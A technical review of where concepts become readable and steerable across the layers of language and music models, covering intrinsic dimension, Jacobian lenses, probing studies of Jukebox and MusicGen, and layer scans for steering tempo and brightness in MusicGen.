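Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate this number from the two nearest neighbours of each point. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbour, and let

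μ = r₂ / r₁

In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. The shell between the two neighbours is therefore R = μ^d − 1 times as large as the ball inside it. If the points are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood, the probability that this ratio exceeds R is 1/(1 + R), however densely they lie. It follows that the share of points with a distance ratio below μ is

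F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

and solving for d gives

d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ

In practice, Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, estimate F from each ratio's rank and plot −log(1 − F) against log μ. The slope of a straight line through the origin is the estimate of d. At the median ratio F is one half, which leads to the short form in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026):

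d = log 2 / log μ

In high dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than its nearest. A median ratio of 1.41 between the two distances means two dimensions, and a ratio of 1.07 means about ten.

Facco and colleagues estimated 14.09 dimensions for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet, using 2,500 points. Outliers can distort the estimate. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme points, it was 6.05, but rose to 22.16 when they dropped the largest 10% of the ratios. Fine noise can also inflate the estimate, so Cheng and colleagues used an extension of the method that compares more distant neighbours, and chose a range of distances over which the estimate was stable.

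They applied this to passages of 20 tokens from three text collections, using the activation at each passage's last token. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In most models it began to rise at about layer 6 or 7 of 32 and had mostly fallen by layer 20 (19–63% of depth). In OPT the peak came later, at about layers 17–23 (53–72%). Shuffling the words kept the dimension low throughout, and Pythia's peak grew during training, so the peak depends on structure the model has learned.

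This can be consistent with the dip in entropy that Skean and colleagues found in the middle layers, because intrinsic dimension also counts directions with little variation. Activations that vary a great deal along one direction and slightly along nine others have low entropy and an intrinsic dimension of ten. Studies do disagree, however, about where semantic information is located. Cheng and colleagues note that Valeriani and colleagues found it in the low-dimensional valley after the first peak, and suggest that the difference may come from the choice of token positions and classifier.

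Probes for grammar and meaning were most accurate within the peak, as were classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments. Models whose peak began earlier also tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and average prediction error. That correlation was calculated from 15 combinations of model and text collection, but only five models.

None of these experiments intervened in the activations. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues selected for Llama 3 8B came from layer 12 (38% depth), which lies within the peak. This is weak evidence because the peak covers more than 40% of the network. OPT would be a better test, since its best steering layers should be deeper than Llama's if the peak matters. Probe accuracy also stayed high after the peak ended. Intrinsic dimension can help explain where a concept becomes readable, but not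 why steering weakens in later layers.

If this account holds for a music model, the curve should peak at the depth where the performance of probes for musical properties levels off, and it should be lower when the music's codec frames are shuffled.

### A window between concept and output

Steering depends on the layers that come after the intervention. A small push v that enters layer l leaves it as roughly v + F(l)v, where the matrix F(l) contains the slopes of the layer's update. By the time the push reaches layer m, it has become

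Δh(m) ≈ (I + F(m−1)) … (I + F(l)) v

This product of matrices is the layer-to-layer Jacobian. The identity matrix I passes the push on unchanged, and each F adds one layer's response. For example, if every layer enlarged the push by 5%, it would be 2.7 times as large after 20 layers but only 1.1 times after two. The layers it passes through can also turn the push into other features, and attention can carry it to later positions.

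This suggests a window of suitable layers whose start and end are set by different requirements. The experimenter needs to compute the vector from examples at a layer where the concept has already formed, and add it at a layer with enough others after it. This fits what Panickssery and colleagues found when they tested the layers of Llama 2 7B. Their vector still worked when added at layers before the one it was computed from, but it lost much of its effect when added just past the middle.

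The direction must also keep its meaning between the two layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on all layers of a model. They found that for a single token, many features were active at only one layer, although they had expected a feature to stay active once it had appeared.

In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand searched for the directions at a source layer that produce the largest changes at a target layer, which takes about 15 passes through the model per pair of layers. Across seven tests of risky AI behaviour, these directions steered Qwen3-14B more strongly than the difference-in-means method of Panickssery and colleagues. Steering therefore seems to depend on how strongly a vector influences later layers, as well as how accurately it captures the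 contrast between examples.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces the connections through which vectors for refusal take effect. About 10% of the model's connections are enough to reproduce the effect, and vectors produced by different methods act through similar connections. If steering needs particular connections, a vector added after them cannot have the same effect. The result covers only refusal, so it does not show how deep in the model these connections lie for other concepts.

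Anthropic used Jacobians to find out at what depth abstract content exists. It published the results in July 2026, in the paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and a shorter summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The method, the Jacobian lens, averages the Jacobian from a layer l to the final layer:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

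The average covers 1,000 prompts and, within each, every pair of positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t. Multiplying an activation by J(l) and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Unlike the logit lens, this method accounts for changes of coordinates between layers.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and gave depth only as a percentage. In the first third or so of the network, the word lists are mostly noise. From about 38%, they contain concepts that persist across tokens and need not appear in the text, such as "halfway" while the model counts to five. After about 92%, the lists switch to the next token. The researchers call the layers between these two points a workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which many brain processes share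 a small store of information.

The researchers acknowledge that the lens might fail in early layers, but another experiment supports the lower boundary without using the lens. They replaced a country's name with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two countries, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation moved in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

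The paper also reports that MLPs amplify the lens directions about as much as random ones before the workspace and up to roughly ten times as much within it, with the ratio falling again near the output. Separately, the researchers computed a vector for each concept from the model's activations and split it into a part along the lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and exchanged its choice for another. Exchanging the lens part put the new choice among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while exchanging an equally large remainder did so in 5%. Most of what distinguishes a concept in the activations thus had little influence on the model's answer, though it might help a probe.

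| Source | Model | What happens | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Pythia | peak in intrinsic dimension | about layers 6–20 of 32 (19–63%) |
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT | peak in intrinsic dimension | about layers 17–23 of 32 (53–72%) |
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | turn towards the next token | about 50% |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | abstract content in the lens | about 38–92% |

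The workspace ends much later than the turn that Lad and colleagues describe. The models and the lenses differ, so the gap has no single explanation. Abstract content at 90% of depth does not make that depth a good place to steer, because few layers remain to act on a change. Anthropic's researchers removed lens directions at 38–54% of depth to see how the model's descriptions of experience changed. They chose this range because interventions at later layers tended to make the text less coherent.

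In MusicGen, the window explanation predicts that a concept remains readable at layers where steering no longer works. The upper limit on which layers can be steered may be less strict in a diffusion model, because each denoising step starts from the result of the previous one. Steering a late layer at an early step can therefore still influence every layer at the following steps. MusicGen's output also returns as input, but only as the selected codec tokens.

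### Activations grow with depth

Some of the apparent advantage of middle layers may come from how experimenters set steering strength. Lawson and colleagues measured activations over 10 million tokens and found that their average length (norm) increases from layer to layer. Dang and Ngo (2026) list sensitivity to such differences as one weakness of adding vectors to activations.

Suppose that activations have a length of 10 at an early layer, 40 at a middle layer and 160 at a late one, and that an experimenter adds a vector of length 8 at each. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, the effects are as follows:

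| Layer | Length of activation | Size of push relative to activation | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 80% | 39° |
| Middle | 40 | 20% | 11° |
| Late | 160 | 5% | 3° |

Many transformers rescale activations before each layer processes them, so a change in direction matters more than a change in length. If steering vectors of the same length are added at an early, middle and late layer, the early one may be large enough to make the output incoherent, and the late one too small to have a noticeable effect. The middle layer would then seem easiest to steer even if all three responded equally well to a vector of suitable length. For the vector to be 20% of the activation's length at each layer, it would need lengths of 2, 8 and 32, respectively.

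The source of the vector determines how serious this problem is. A difference-in-means vector computed separately at each layer may grow along with the activations, in which case a coefficient of 1 changes them by a similar proportion at every layer. The distortion is greatest for vectors of fixed length, such as a probe direction scaled to length one or a single vector reused across layers. Restoring the activation's original length after the addition does not help, because rescaling does not change the angle by which the addition turned it, such as 3°.

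A vector added at an early layer also stays in the residual stream. If no layer cancels it, the vector of length 8 is still there at the late layer, where it makes up 5% of the activation's length, the same share as if it had been added there directly. Any further difference between early and late steering must come from how the layers in between respond to the vector, which is the mechanism behind the window explanation.

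Norm growth cannot explain all the results from language models. Venhoff and colleagues corrected for it and still found the best layers around the middle, although they did not search the early layers. The drop in Llama 2 7B is also hard to attribute to norm growth, because gradual growth should weaken a fixed vector's effect gradually.

Testing several coefficients at every layer of MusicGen could separate the two explanations. If norm growth is responsible, the best layer for a vector of fixed length should move deeper as the coefficient increases. If the window is responsible, no coefficient should make steering at the last layers work as well as steering at the middle ones without damaging the music.

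## At what depth can musical properties be read out of music models?

In an early layer-by-layer study of a music generator, *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval*, Castellon, Donahue and Liang (2021) tested whether a model trained to generate music also learns information that helps to classify it. They used Jukebox, which has 72 layers and predicts about 345 codec tokens per second of sound. They fed it recordings with the artist and genre fields set to "unknown" and averaged each layer's activations over 24 seconds. They then trained probes to predict descriptive tags, genre, key and emotion.

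"Codified Audio Language Modeling Learns Useful Representations for Music Information Retrieval" uses layer 36 of Jukebox, at 50% of the model's depth. Averaged over four tasks, linear probes performed best near the middle, which matched earlier results from language models. Layer 36 was also practical because the first 36 layers fit on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory and the whole model does not. Sampling several layers across the network, or picking layers separately for each task, worked no better.

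The clearest result was for key, the scale and home note of a piece. Layer 36 of Jukebox reached 66.7 on a score that gives partial credit for near misses. Answering "F minor" every time would score 15.0, and two networks trained to predict tags scored slightly lower. The genre result is harder to interpret because Jukebox received genre labels during training. The average over four tasks can also hide differences between them, since only one is about pitch.

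### Music theory in isolation

In real recordings, a probe can predict one property from another. Dance music tends to be fast and electronic, for instance, so a probe for tempo might rely on the sound of a synthesiser. Wei and colleagues avoided this by generating SynTheory, a dataset of more than 100,000 clips that varies one concept at a time. The clips for notes, intervals, scales, chords and chord progressions use the same 92 instruments and a steady rhythm. The clips for tempo and time signature use only five percussive click sounds.

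The tempo probe was trained on clips from the middle 70% of a range from 50 to 210 beats per minute and tested on the slower and faster clips, so it had to extrapolate. The tempo score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, and the other scores are shares of correct answers. The table gives the score at the best layer for each concept. It also gives scores for the codec's vectors before they enter MusicGen's layers and for a combination of conventional acoustic features.

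| Concept | Jukebox | MusicGen-Small | MusicGen-Large | Codec only | Conventional features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.866 | 0.729 | 0.941 |
| Intervals | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.997 |
| Scales | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.383 | 0.972 |
| Chord quality | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.879 | 0.992 |
| Chord progressions | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.901 | 0.330 | 0.868 |
| Tempo | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
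| Time signature | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.905 | 0.677 | 0.833 |

The generators outperform conventional features most on chord progressions and time signatures, which a listener needs several beats to recognise. Conventional features do at least as well as MusicGen on notes, intervals, scales and chords.

Average accuracy over the seven concepts is high and nearly flat from the first layer to the last in MusicGen-Small. In the medium and large versions, it drops steeply in the first few layers, then climbs gradually and falls slightly near the end. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model may encode music theory more efficiently. The flat curve could also be a ceiling effect, because most of these concepts are easy to read from the sound itself and the residual stream can carry them through every layer. Chord progressions and time signatures would be a better test of where the network computes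 something new, but the published curve averages them with the easier concepts.

### Single attention heads

Each transformer layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. In *Understanding and Controlling Generative Music Transformers by Probing Individual Attention Heads*, Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe on every head of MusicGen. The large version has 48 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,536 in total, and each head outputs 64 numbers.

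The test for instruments used recordings with a separate track for each instrument. It compared the full mix with the same mix minus one track, such as the drums, so that the two sets differed only in that instrument. Probes on the best heads recognised drums and bass well but did worse on guitar and piano. Accuracy also varied widely between heads in the same layer, which a probe on the whole layer would not reveal.

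The number of heads that supported accurate probes depended on the property. For key, only a few did, and three quarters of all heads scored in the two lowest bands of the histogram. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026) also finds that harmony is localised, in transformers that process notes instead of sound. For emotion, most heads in the earlier layers did about equally well, especially in layer 7 (15% depth). The single best head was in layer 27 (56% depth), but saying that emotion "peaks" there would be misleading because it describes only that head.

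Koo and colleagues found higher scores in larger models, the opposite of the SynTheory result. The best head scored 46.6 for key in MusicGen-Small and 58.5 in MusicGen-Large. Each head has 64 outputs in every model size, so the probes are equally large. But the large model has 1,536 heads and the small one only a few hundred, so the large model's best score is more likely to be high by chance. Neither experiment settles whether larger versions of MusicGen encode music theory better.

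*SMITIN* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of probe to add an instrument to the music. The method pushes each head in the direction of its probe's weights, and pushes harder where the probe is more accurate:

w = ((accuracy − lowest accuracy) / (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy))³

If accuracies range from 0.5 to 0.9, a head with 0.9 gets a weight of 1 and a head with 0.7 gets 0.125. The 16 most accurate probes monitor the music as the model generates it, and the push stops once they detect the instrument. One measure of success uses these same probes, so it could overstate the effect if the push changes their readings more than it changes the sound. Koo and colleagues therefore also ran listening tests.

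### Chords in MusicGen and MERT

*Do Music LLMs Learn Symbolic Concepts?* (Ma, Li and Xia, 2024) examined how MusicGen and MERT, a model built for analysing music, represent pitch and chords. Both models represented pitch and chord root, the note on which a chord is built, more strongly in deeper layers. They also retained pitch better than instrument timbre, and chord root better than chord quality, such as major or minor.

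In *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs*, Ma and Xia (2024) found that linear probes had trouble identifying the quality of single chords in MusicGen. On SynTheory, however, Wei and colleagues' probes of MusicGen scored 0.99 for the same property. The type of probe may explain the difference. Wei and colleagues used a small neural network with 512 hidden units, which can combine a layer's values in ways that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, cannot. Whether a chord is major depends on the distance between two notes, so a layer could represent both notes clearly without having a single direction for "major".

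Ma and Xia then added directions for other musical concepts to the residual stream, and the probes for chord quality became much more accurate. Changing a single head position across all layers was enough for a large gain. This suggests that the information about chord quality was already present, but in a form the probe could not use. However, the gain is in the probe's accuracy, so it doesn't show that MusicGen would generate different chords.

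### Twelve models compared

By far the broadest comparison is by Kanatas, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Layer?* They tested 12 models that had learned in three different ways:

- Masked encoders learn to fill in hidden parts of a recording from the sound on both sides, much as BERT fills in missing words. The five in the study are two versions of MERT, plus MusicFM, MuQ and OMAR-RQ.
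- Autoregressive models predict the next codec token from the previous ones. These are three sizes of MusicGen and two of YuE, which turns lyrics into songs.
- Contrastive models learn to give matching items similar vectors and other items different ones. CLAP matches recordings with captions, and Myna matches partly hidden copies of the same recording.

The 15 tasks fall into five groups. Tonal tasks cover key, pitch and chords, and rhythm tasks cover the positions of beats and downbeats (the first beat of each bar). Semantic tasks include genre, emotion, tags and the function of a passage, such as verse or chorus. The one timbre task is to identify an instrument's family. The last task compares distances between activations directly with human judgements of which clips sound alike. All the other tasks use a probe with one hidden layer of 512 units.

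| Training | Number of layers | Tonal tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 12 or 24 | about 30% (layer 4 of 12, 7 of 24) | semantic about 53% (layer 6 of 12, 13 of 24); rhythm about 64% (layer 8 of 12, 15 of 24) |
| Autoregressive | 24, 32 or 48 | deepest layers | most in an intermediate band |
| Contrastive | 12 or 21 | earlier than other tasks | near the final layer |

In the masked and autoregressive models, intermediate layers consistently performed better than the last layer. In the autoregressive models, the range of layers that performed well on non-tonal tasks tended to narrow as the models grew.

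These results help explain why the earlier curves differ. Three of the four tasks for Jukebox were non-tonal, so their average should peak in the middle layers, as it did. Five of the seven SynTheory concepts are tonal, so their average should keep rising well past the middle, as it did in the larger MusicGen models. Ma and colleagues also found that deeper layers represent pitch and chord root more strongly. The flat curve of MusicGen-Small is the only one that doesn't fit this pattern.

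It is unclear why tonal information becomes clearest so late in autoregressive models. One possibility is that pitch becomes more prominent as the model forms its prediction, because the next codec tokens have to contain notes that fit the harmony. But masked encoders also predict tokens that describe sound, and their performance on tonal tasks peaks in early layers. The two groups of models differ in training data, architecture and direction of prediction, and Kanatas and colleagues say that only controlled training experiments could separate these influences.

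Contrastive training compares the networks' final output vectors, so the last layer has to summarise the whole clip, whereas the last layer of a predictive model has to supply details of particular tokens. The contrastive results therefore support the idea that intermediate layers do well in predictive models because the final layers specialise in output, although two contrastive models are a small sample.

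### Individual tasks in masked encoders

The percentages for masked encoders are averages, which Kanatas and colleagues themselves call coarse and fragile. *Layer-wise Investigation of Large-Scale Self-Supervised Music Representation Models* (Zhou, Zhou and Chen, 2025) gives the best layer for each task in two of these encoders, both with 12 layers.

| Task | Best layer in MusicFM | Best layer in MuQ |
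|---|---|---|
| Identifying the singer | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) |
| Pitch | 1 (8%) | 2 (17%) |
| Instrument | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) |
| Key | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| Genre | 5 (42%) | 6 (50%) |
| Emotion | 5 (42%) | 6 (50%) |
| Singing technique | 6 (50%) | 7 (58%) |
| Song structure | 6 (50%) | 9 (75%) |

Zhou and colleagues describe this as a progression from acoustic properties to semantic ones, and the layers' similarity to the input falls steadily with depth. The progression resembles the order that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT, where parts of speech came before semantic roles. But more abstract properties do not always come later. In the larger comparison, beats come later than genre, though most listeners would call genre more abstract. Perhaps beat tracking comes late because it requires precise timing as well as context from several bars.

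The results also cast doubt on one way of measuring depth. Like Tenney and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues trained some probes on a weighted sum of all layers and checked which layer received the most weight. This was usually not the layer that did best alone. For genre in MusicFM, the probe put the most weight on layer 9 (75%), while the best single layer was 5 (42%). For instruments in MuQ, the layers were 11 (92%) and 3 (25%). A large weight may mean that a layer adds something the others lack, even if it does poorly alone.

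### Does intrinsic dimension predict the best layer?

Kanatas and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension is highest at the layers where musical probes score best. They estimated it with the method of Facco and colleagues, using 10,000 clips of 15 seconds each, one per track. Their measure was the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the layers on the two scales:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n (n² − 1))

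Here n is the number of layers and d is the difference between a layer's two ranks. Suppose four layers rank 1, 3, 4 and 2 by dimension and 1, 4, 3 and 2 by probe score. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Intrinsic dimension had a mean correlation of 0.76 with performance across non-tonal tasks, the highest of all the standard measures. The match was closest in large autoregressive models, where intrinsic dimension peaked sharply in the layers that did best on semantic and rhythm tasks. This agrees with the results from language models. However, both intrinsic dimension and performance are low in the first and last layers and high in between, so any other quantity with that shape would also correlate with performance. Some of the correlations weakened or changed sign once Kanatas and colleagues controlled for depth. They did not test whether shuffling the music removes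 the peak, as shuffling words does in language models.

Curvature, the average angle between successive steps of the activation, was the better predictor of rhythm performance in masked encoders. Layers with lower curvature gave more accurate beat and downbeat locations, with correlations of −0.69 and −0.76. In autoregressive models the correlations were almost the same, at −0.68 and −0.67.

The relation between other measures and layer quality depended on the model. LiDAR, which should be high when a layer separates clips despite added noise and similar changes, was higher at the better layers of YuE but lower at the better layers of MusicGen. Skean and colleagues had found the same unexpected negative relation in the language model Pythia-410M. None of the standard measures reliably showed which of several models was best. For example, effective rank counts how many directions a layer uses,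 but across models it mostly reflected how many numbers each activation has.

### Pitch and transposition

All the standard measures failed on tonal tasks, so Kanatas and colleagues designed one for pitch. Transposing a recording moves every note by the same number of semitones, and if a layer represents pitch well, its representation should change predictably.

At each layer, a linear probe turns the activation into 12 shares, one per key signature. The method places the 12 key signatures on the circle of fifths, where neighbours are 30 degrees apart and their keys differ by seven semitones, and calculates an angle from the shares. Moving up by one semitone takes seven steps round this circle. Transposing by k semitones should therefore turn the angle by

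7 × 30° × k = 210° × k

For two semitones this is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees or two steps: from C to G to D. The probe learns from recordings and their transposed copies, without anyone having to label the keys. The score for pitch-transposition equivariance (PTE) is then

PTE = 1 − d/2

where d is the typical distance between the measured turn and the correct one, with both drawn as points on a circle of radius 1. A layer that always turns correctly scores 1, and random turns would give about 0.29.

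PTE's correlation with tonal performance averaged 0.80, and was higher for pitch (0.87) and key (0.83) than for chords (about 0.6). PTE is less independent of the tasks than intrinsic dimension because it trains a linear probe to extract pitch, while intrinsic dimension describes the shape of the activations and involves no training. PTE's success shows that a test without labels can find the layers where key is readable, but it doesn't explain why key is readable there.

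### The cost of choosing the middle layer

Many users of these models take activations from halfway through the network. Kanatas and colleagues calculated how many percentage points lower this halfway layer scores than the best single layer for each model and task.

| Choice | Masked models | Autoregressive models | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer ranked first by a measure such as intrinsic dimension or PTE | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
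| Best of the three layers ranked highest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Learned weighted sum of all layers | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Middle layer | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Final layer | 3.5 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

The middle layer is a reasonable default for a masked model, where scores for tasks such as tagging change little with depth. In autoregressive models, the middle layer scores 3.4 points below the best layer, because good performance is limited to a narrower range of layers whose position varies between models. It is still a better choice than the final layer, which scores 6.3 points below the best.

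Choosing the best layer after seeing the results exaggerates the gaps, as it does in the comparison by Skean and colleagues. The effect may be slightly greater for the autoregressive models, which have more layers to choose from. The results in the first two rows may be too optimistic, because Kanatas and colleagues matched a measure to each family of tasks after seeing which one correlated best.

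On beat tracking and chord recognition, a trained network that combined all layers scored 2.7–4.4 points higher on average than the best single layer. The information these tasks need seems to be spread over several depths, so looking for a single best layer may be the wrong approach for them.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A property can be readable at a layer even if the model does not depend on it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, h = (x, y), where x follows the beat and y identifies the singer. If the rest of the network depends only on x, then

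output = 1 × x + 0 × y

A probe with weights (0, 1) reads the singer perfectly. Yet someone who changed y would hear no difference in the music.

Trained networks can carry information that their task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a test with artificial data in which one property varied at random and was unrelated to the task the network was learning. Probes still detected the property well above chance. In music models, the singer's identity is readable from the first layer of MusicFM and MuQ, as one would expect if it came almost directly from the sound.

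To measure how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself, *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends a control that Hewitt and Liang developed for language models, in which the experimenter trains the same probe on random labels:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Training a probe on random labels as a control helps show whether its score reflects memorisation. If a probe scores 0.95 on real labels and 0.90 on random ones, it has mostly memorised its examples, whereas a score of 0.20 on random labels would indicate that it has found some structure in the activations. This control matters most for probes with a hidden layer, and all the larger comparisons here used such probes. Low scores are also inconclusive because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find, as chord quality in MusicGen shows. Belinkov points out that a probe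 can only find what the experimenter thought to label. The sparse autoencoders that Singh and colleagues trained on MusicGen avoid this last problem.

Converting a layer directly into sound gives very different results from probing it. In *Exploring the Inner Mechanisms of Large Generative Music Models*, Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues (2024) took the activations of each layer of MusicGen-Small, skipped the remaining layers and passed the result to the codec's decoder. They then used an audio classifier to test whether the instrument named in the prompt (guitar, piano, trumpet or violin) was recognisable. Recognition stayed roughly level for most of the network and improved only in the last four of the 24 layers (88–100% of the depth).

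The probes, in contrast, could detect music theory concepts at every layer of the same model, probably because each probe is trained on its own layer, while the decoder only works properly with activations from the end of the network. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues found that the final layer differs sharply from the others and that sound decoded from earlier layers was often distorted, so their method probably underestimates what those layers contain.

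Castellon, Wei, Kanatas and their colleagues all played existing audio to the models without a text prompt, so their curves show where a model represents the key or genre of music it has received. When someone types "sad jazz", the concept enters every layer of MusicGen through cross-attention, and the layers that act on it may differ from those that represent it in existing audio.

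## Which layers of MusicGen change the music when they are steered?

At least five experiments have steered MusicGen by changing its activations. One of them, *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation* (Facchiano et al.), scanned every layer and found that steering vectors from layers 10–18 had the largest effect on tempo and brightness. The paper calls these layers mid-range, but they most likely lie only 21–38% of the way through the network.

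The other four groups picked a few layers in advance or used probes to choose where to steer. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025) introduces the newest of these methods, which targets notes, chords and other elements of music theory.

| Source | Version of MusicGen | Concepts | Where they steered | Basis for the choice |
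|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facchiano and colleagues | Melody | tempo, brightness | every layer, with a vector from layer 16 or 10 | effect on the music |
| Singh and colleagues | Large | directions found by sparse autoencoders | layer 24, 36 or 46 | statistics of the directions |
| Zhao and colleagues | Large | music theory | all 48 layers, with different weights | probe scores |
| Koo and colleagues | Large | instruments | attention heads in all 48 layers, with different weights | probe accuracy |
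| Joe and colleagues | Small | genre | one layer, number not published | clustering and probe accuracy |

### The layer scan

Because MusicGen-Melody processes the text prompt as part of its sequence, Facchiano and colleagues could compute their difference-in-means vectors from text alone, at each prompt's end-of-sequence token. Besides the 100 fast and 100 slow prompts, they used 100 prompts each for bright and dark timbre. The bright prompts include "A crisp and sparkling electronic dance track", and the dark ones include "A somber and muted electronic dance track".

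They then generated music from 50 neutral prompts, first without steering and then with the vector from each layer in turn. A beat-tracking program estimated the tempo in beats per minute. For brightness they used the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency of the sound, weighted by the strength A of each frequency f:

centroid = Σ f A(f) / Σ A(f)

A sound with equally strong components at 200 and 3,000 hertz has a centroid of 1,600 hertz. If the higher component becomes half as strong, the centroid drops to 1,133 hertz and the sound is duller.

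Vectors from layers 10–18 produced the largest and most consistent shifts in both properties, although Facchiano and colleagues give the range as 10–16 in the caption to the scan results. They state no threshold for including a layer, so the range is approximate.

They also don't state how many layers the model has, but MusicGen-Melody very probably has 48. Facebook's *MusicGen* page for the melody version lists 1.5 billion parameters, the same size that Koo and colleagues give for MusicGen-Medium, which has 48 layers. Facchiano and colleagues also describe their results as consistent with probe accuracy that starts to rise at about 20% of depth. That fits 48 layers better than 24, since layer 10 is at 21% of depth in a 48-layer network and at 42% in a 24-layer one.

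| Layer | Role in the experiment | Relative depth if there are 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | start of the block; chosen for brightness | 21% |
| 16 | end of the block in the caption; chosen for tempo | 33% |
| 18 | end of the block in the text | 38% |

The block therefore falls mostly in the second quarter of the network. It may come so early partly because the vectors describe prompts. The text encoder processes the words "fast" and "slow" before they reach the first layer, so MusicGen does not have to infer the tempo from sound.

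### Where the vector comes from and where it goes

A scan like this can test two different things. Let E(s, t) be the change in tempo when the vector comes from layer s and the experimenter adds it at layer t. If Facchiano and colleagues added each vector only at its own layer, they measured

E(1, 1), E(2, 2), …, E(48, 48)

A peak at layers 10–18 could then mean that these layers supply better vectors, that they respond more strongly to steering, or both. If each vector was added at every layer, only the layer it came from changed during the scan, so the peak would show which layers supply good vectors but not where to add them.

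They write that they inject the vector "during generation" but don't name the layer that receives it, so their description fits either procedure. They use the scan to choose a source layer, and in their final tests they add the chosen vector to every layer. The results therefore support the claim that layers 10–18 supply good vectors for tempo and brightness, but don't show that those layers are the best place to add them.

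An experiment could separate the effects of the source layer s and the target layer t by varying them independently. Panickssery and colleagues partly did this when they added the layer-13 vector of Llama 2 at other layers. Testing every fourth layer as a source and as a target would take 12 × 12 = 144 combinations, or 7,200 clips per direction at one coefficient with 50 prompts each. This is feasible, since Facchiano and colleagues generated more than 20,000 clips for each pair of attributes.

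### One vector everywhere or one per layer

Facchiano and colleagues compared two ways of using the vectors. In the strategy they call All-to-All, each layer receives its own vector:

h′(l) = h(l) + a v(l)

In One-to-All, every layer receives the vector from the best source layer b:

h′(l) = h(l) + a v(b)

They report that One-to-All steered the music more effectively than All-to-All and preserved its quality better, but they give no figures for the comparison. They attribute the success of a single vector to the shared residual stream. All-to-All also uses vectors from layers that did poorly in the scan, which could add unwanted changes. The two strategies probably differ in strength as well, since activations grow with depth and the vectors may grow with them. Telling whether the choice of direction makes the difference would require a comparison at equal strength.

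With either strategy, the additions accumulate. A coefficient of 1.25 adds 1.25 v(b) at each of the 48 layers. If no layer cancelled any of it, the activation would contain 20 v(b) after layer 16 and 60 v(b) at the end. This coefficient therefore can't be compared with a coefficient of 1 at a single layer of a language model.

Two more choices affect the strength. Facchiano and colleagues got better results when they steered at every generation step than when they steered only at the first. They also had to deal with classifier-free guidance, a method that makes the music follow the prompt more closely. At each step, MusicGen makes one prediction c with the prompt and one prediction u without it, then exaggerates the difference:

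output = u + g (c − u)

If steering shifts the predictions with and without the prompt by δ, the output also shifts by δ. If it shifts only the prediction with the prompt, c, the output shifts by gδ, where g is the guidance scale, or 3δ when g = 3. Facchiano and colleagues steered both predictions because this gave better and more stable music. Joe and colleagues steered only c, so the steering coefficients in the two papers are also not directly comparable.

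### How far tempo and brightness moved

For the final test, Facchiano and colleagues used 50 new prompts, a coefficient of 1.25, and the vectors from layer 16 for tempo and layer 10 for brightness.

| Direction | Without steering | With steering | Fréchet Audio Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 134.5 beats per minute | 85.9 | 6.76 |
| Fast | 134.5 beats per minute | 176.0 | 4.64 |
| Dark | 1,799 hertz | 1,077 | 3.49 |
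| Bright | 1,799 hertz | 2,161 | 1.78 |

These changes are large enough that most people would call a song slow at 86 beats per minute and very fast at 176. Because the test used new prompts, the effect is not a result of picking the layers and the coefficient after seeing the scores.

The Fréchet Audio Distance is harder to interpret because it increases with any change in the music, including the intended one. The dark vector moved the centroid twice as far as the bright vector, and its Fréchet Audio Distance was also about twice as large. A distance of 6.76 for slow music may therefore partly reflect its slowness rather than poor sound. Facchiano and colleagues report no listening test that could distinguish the two.

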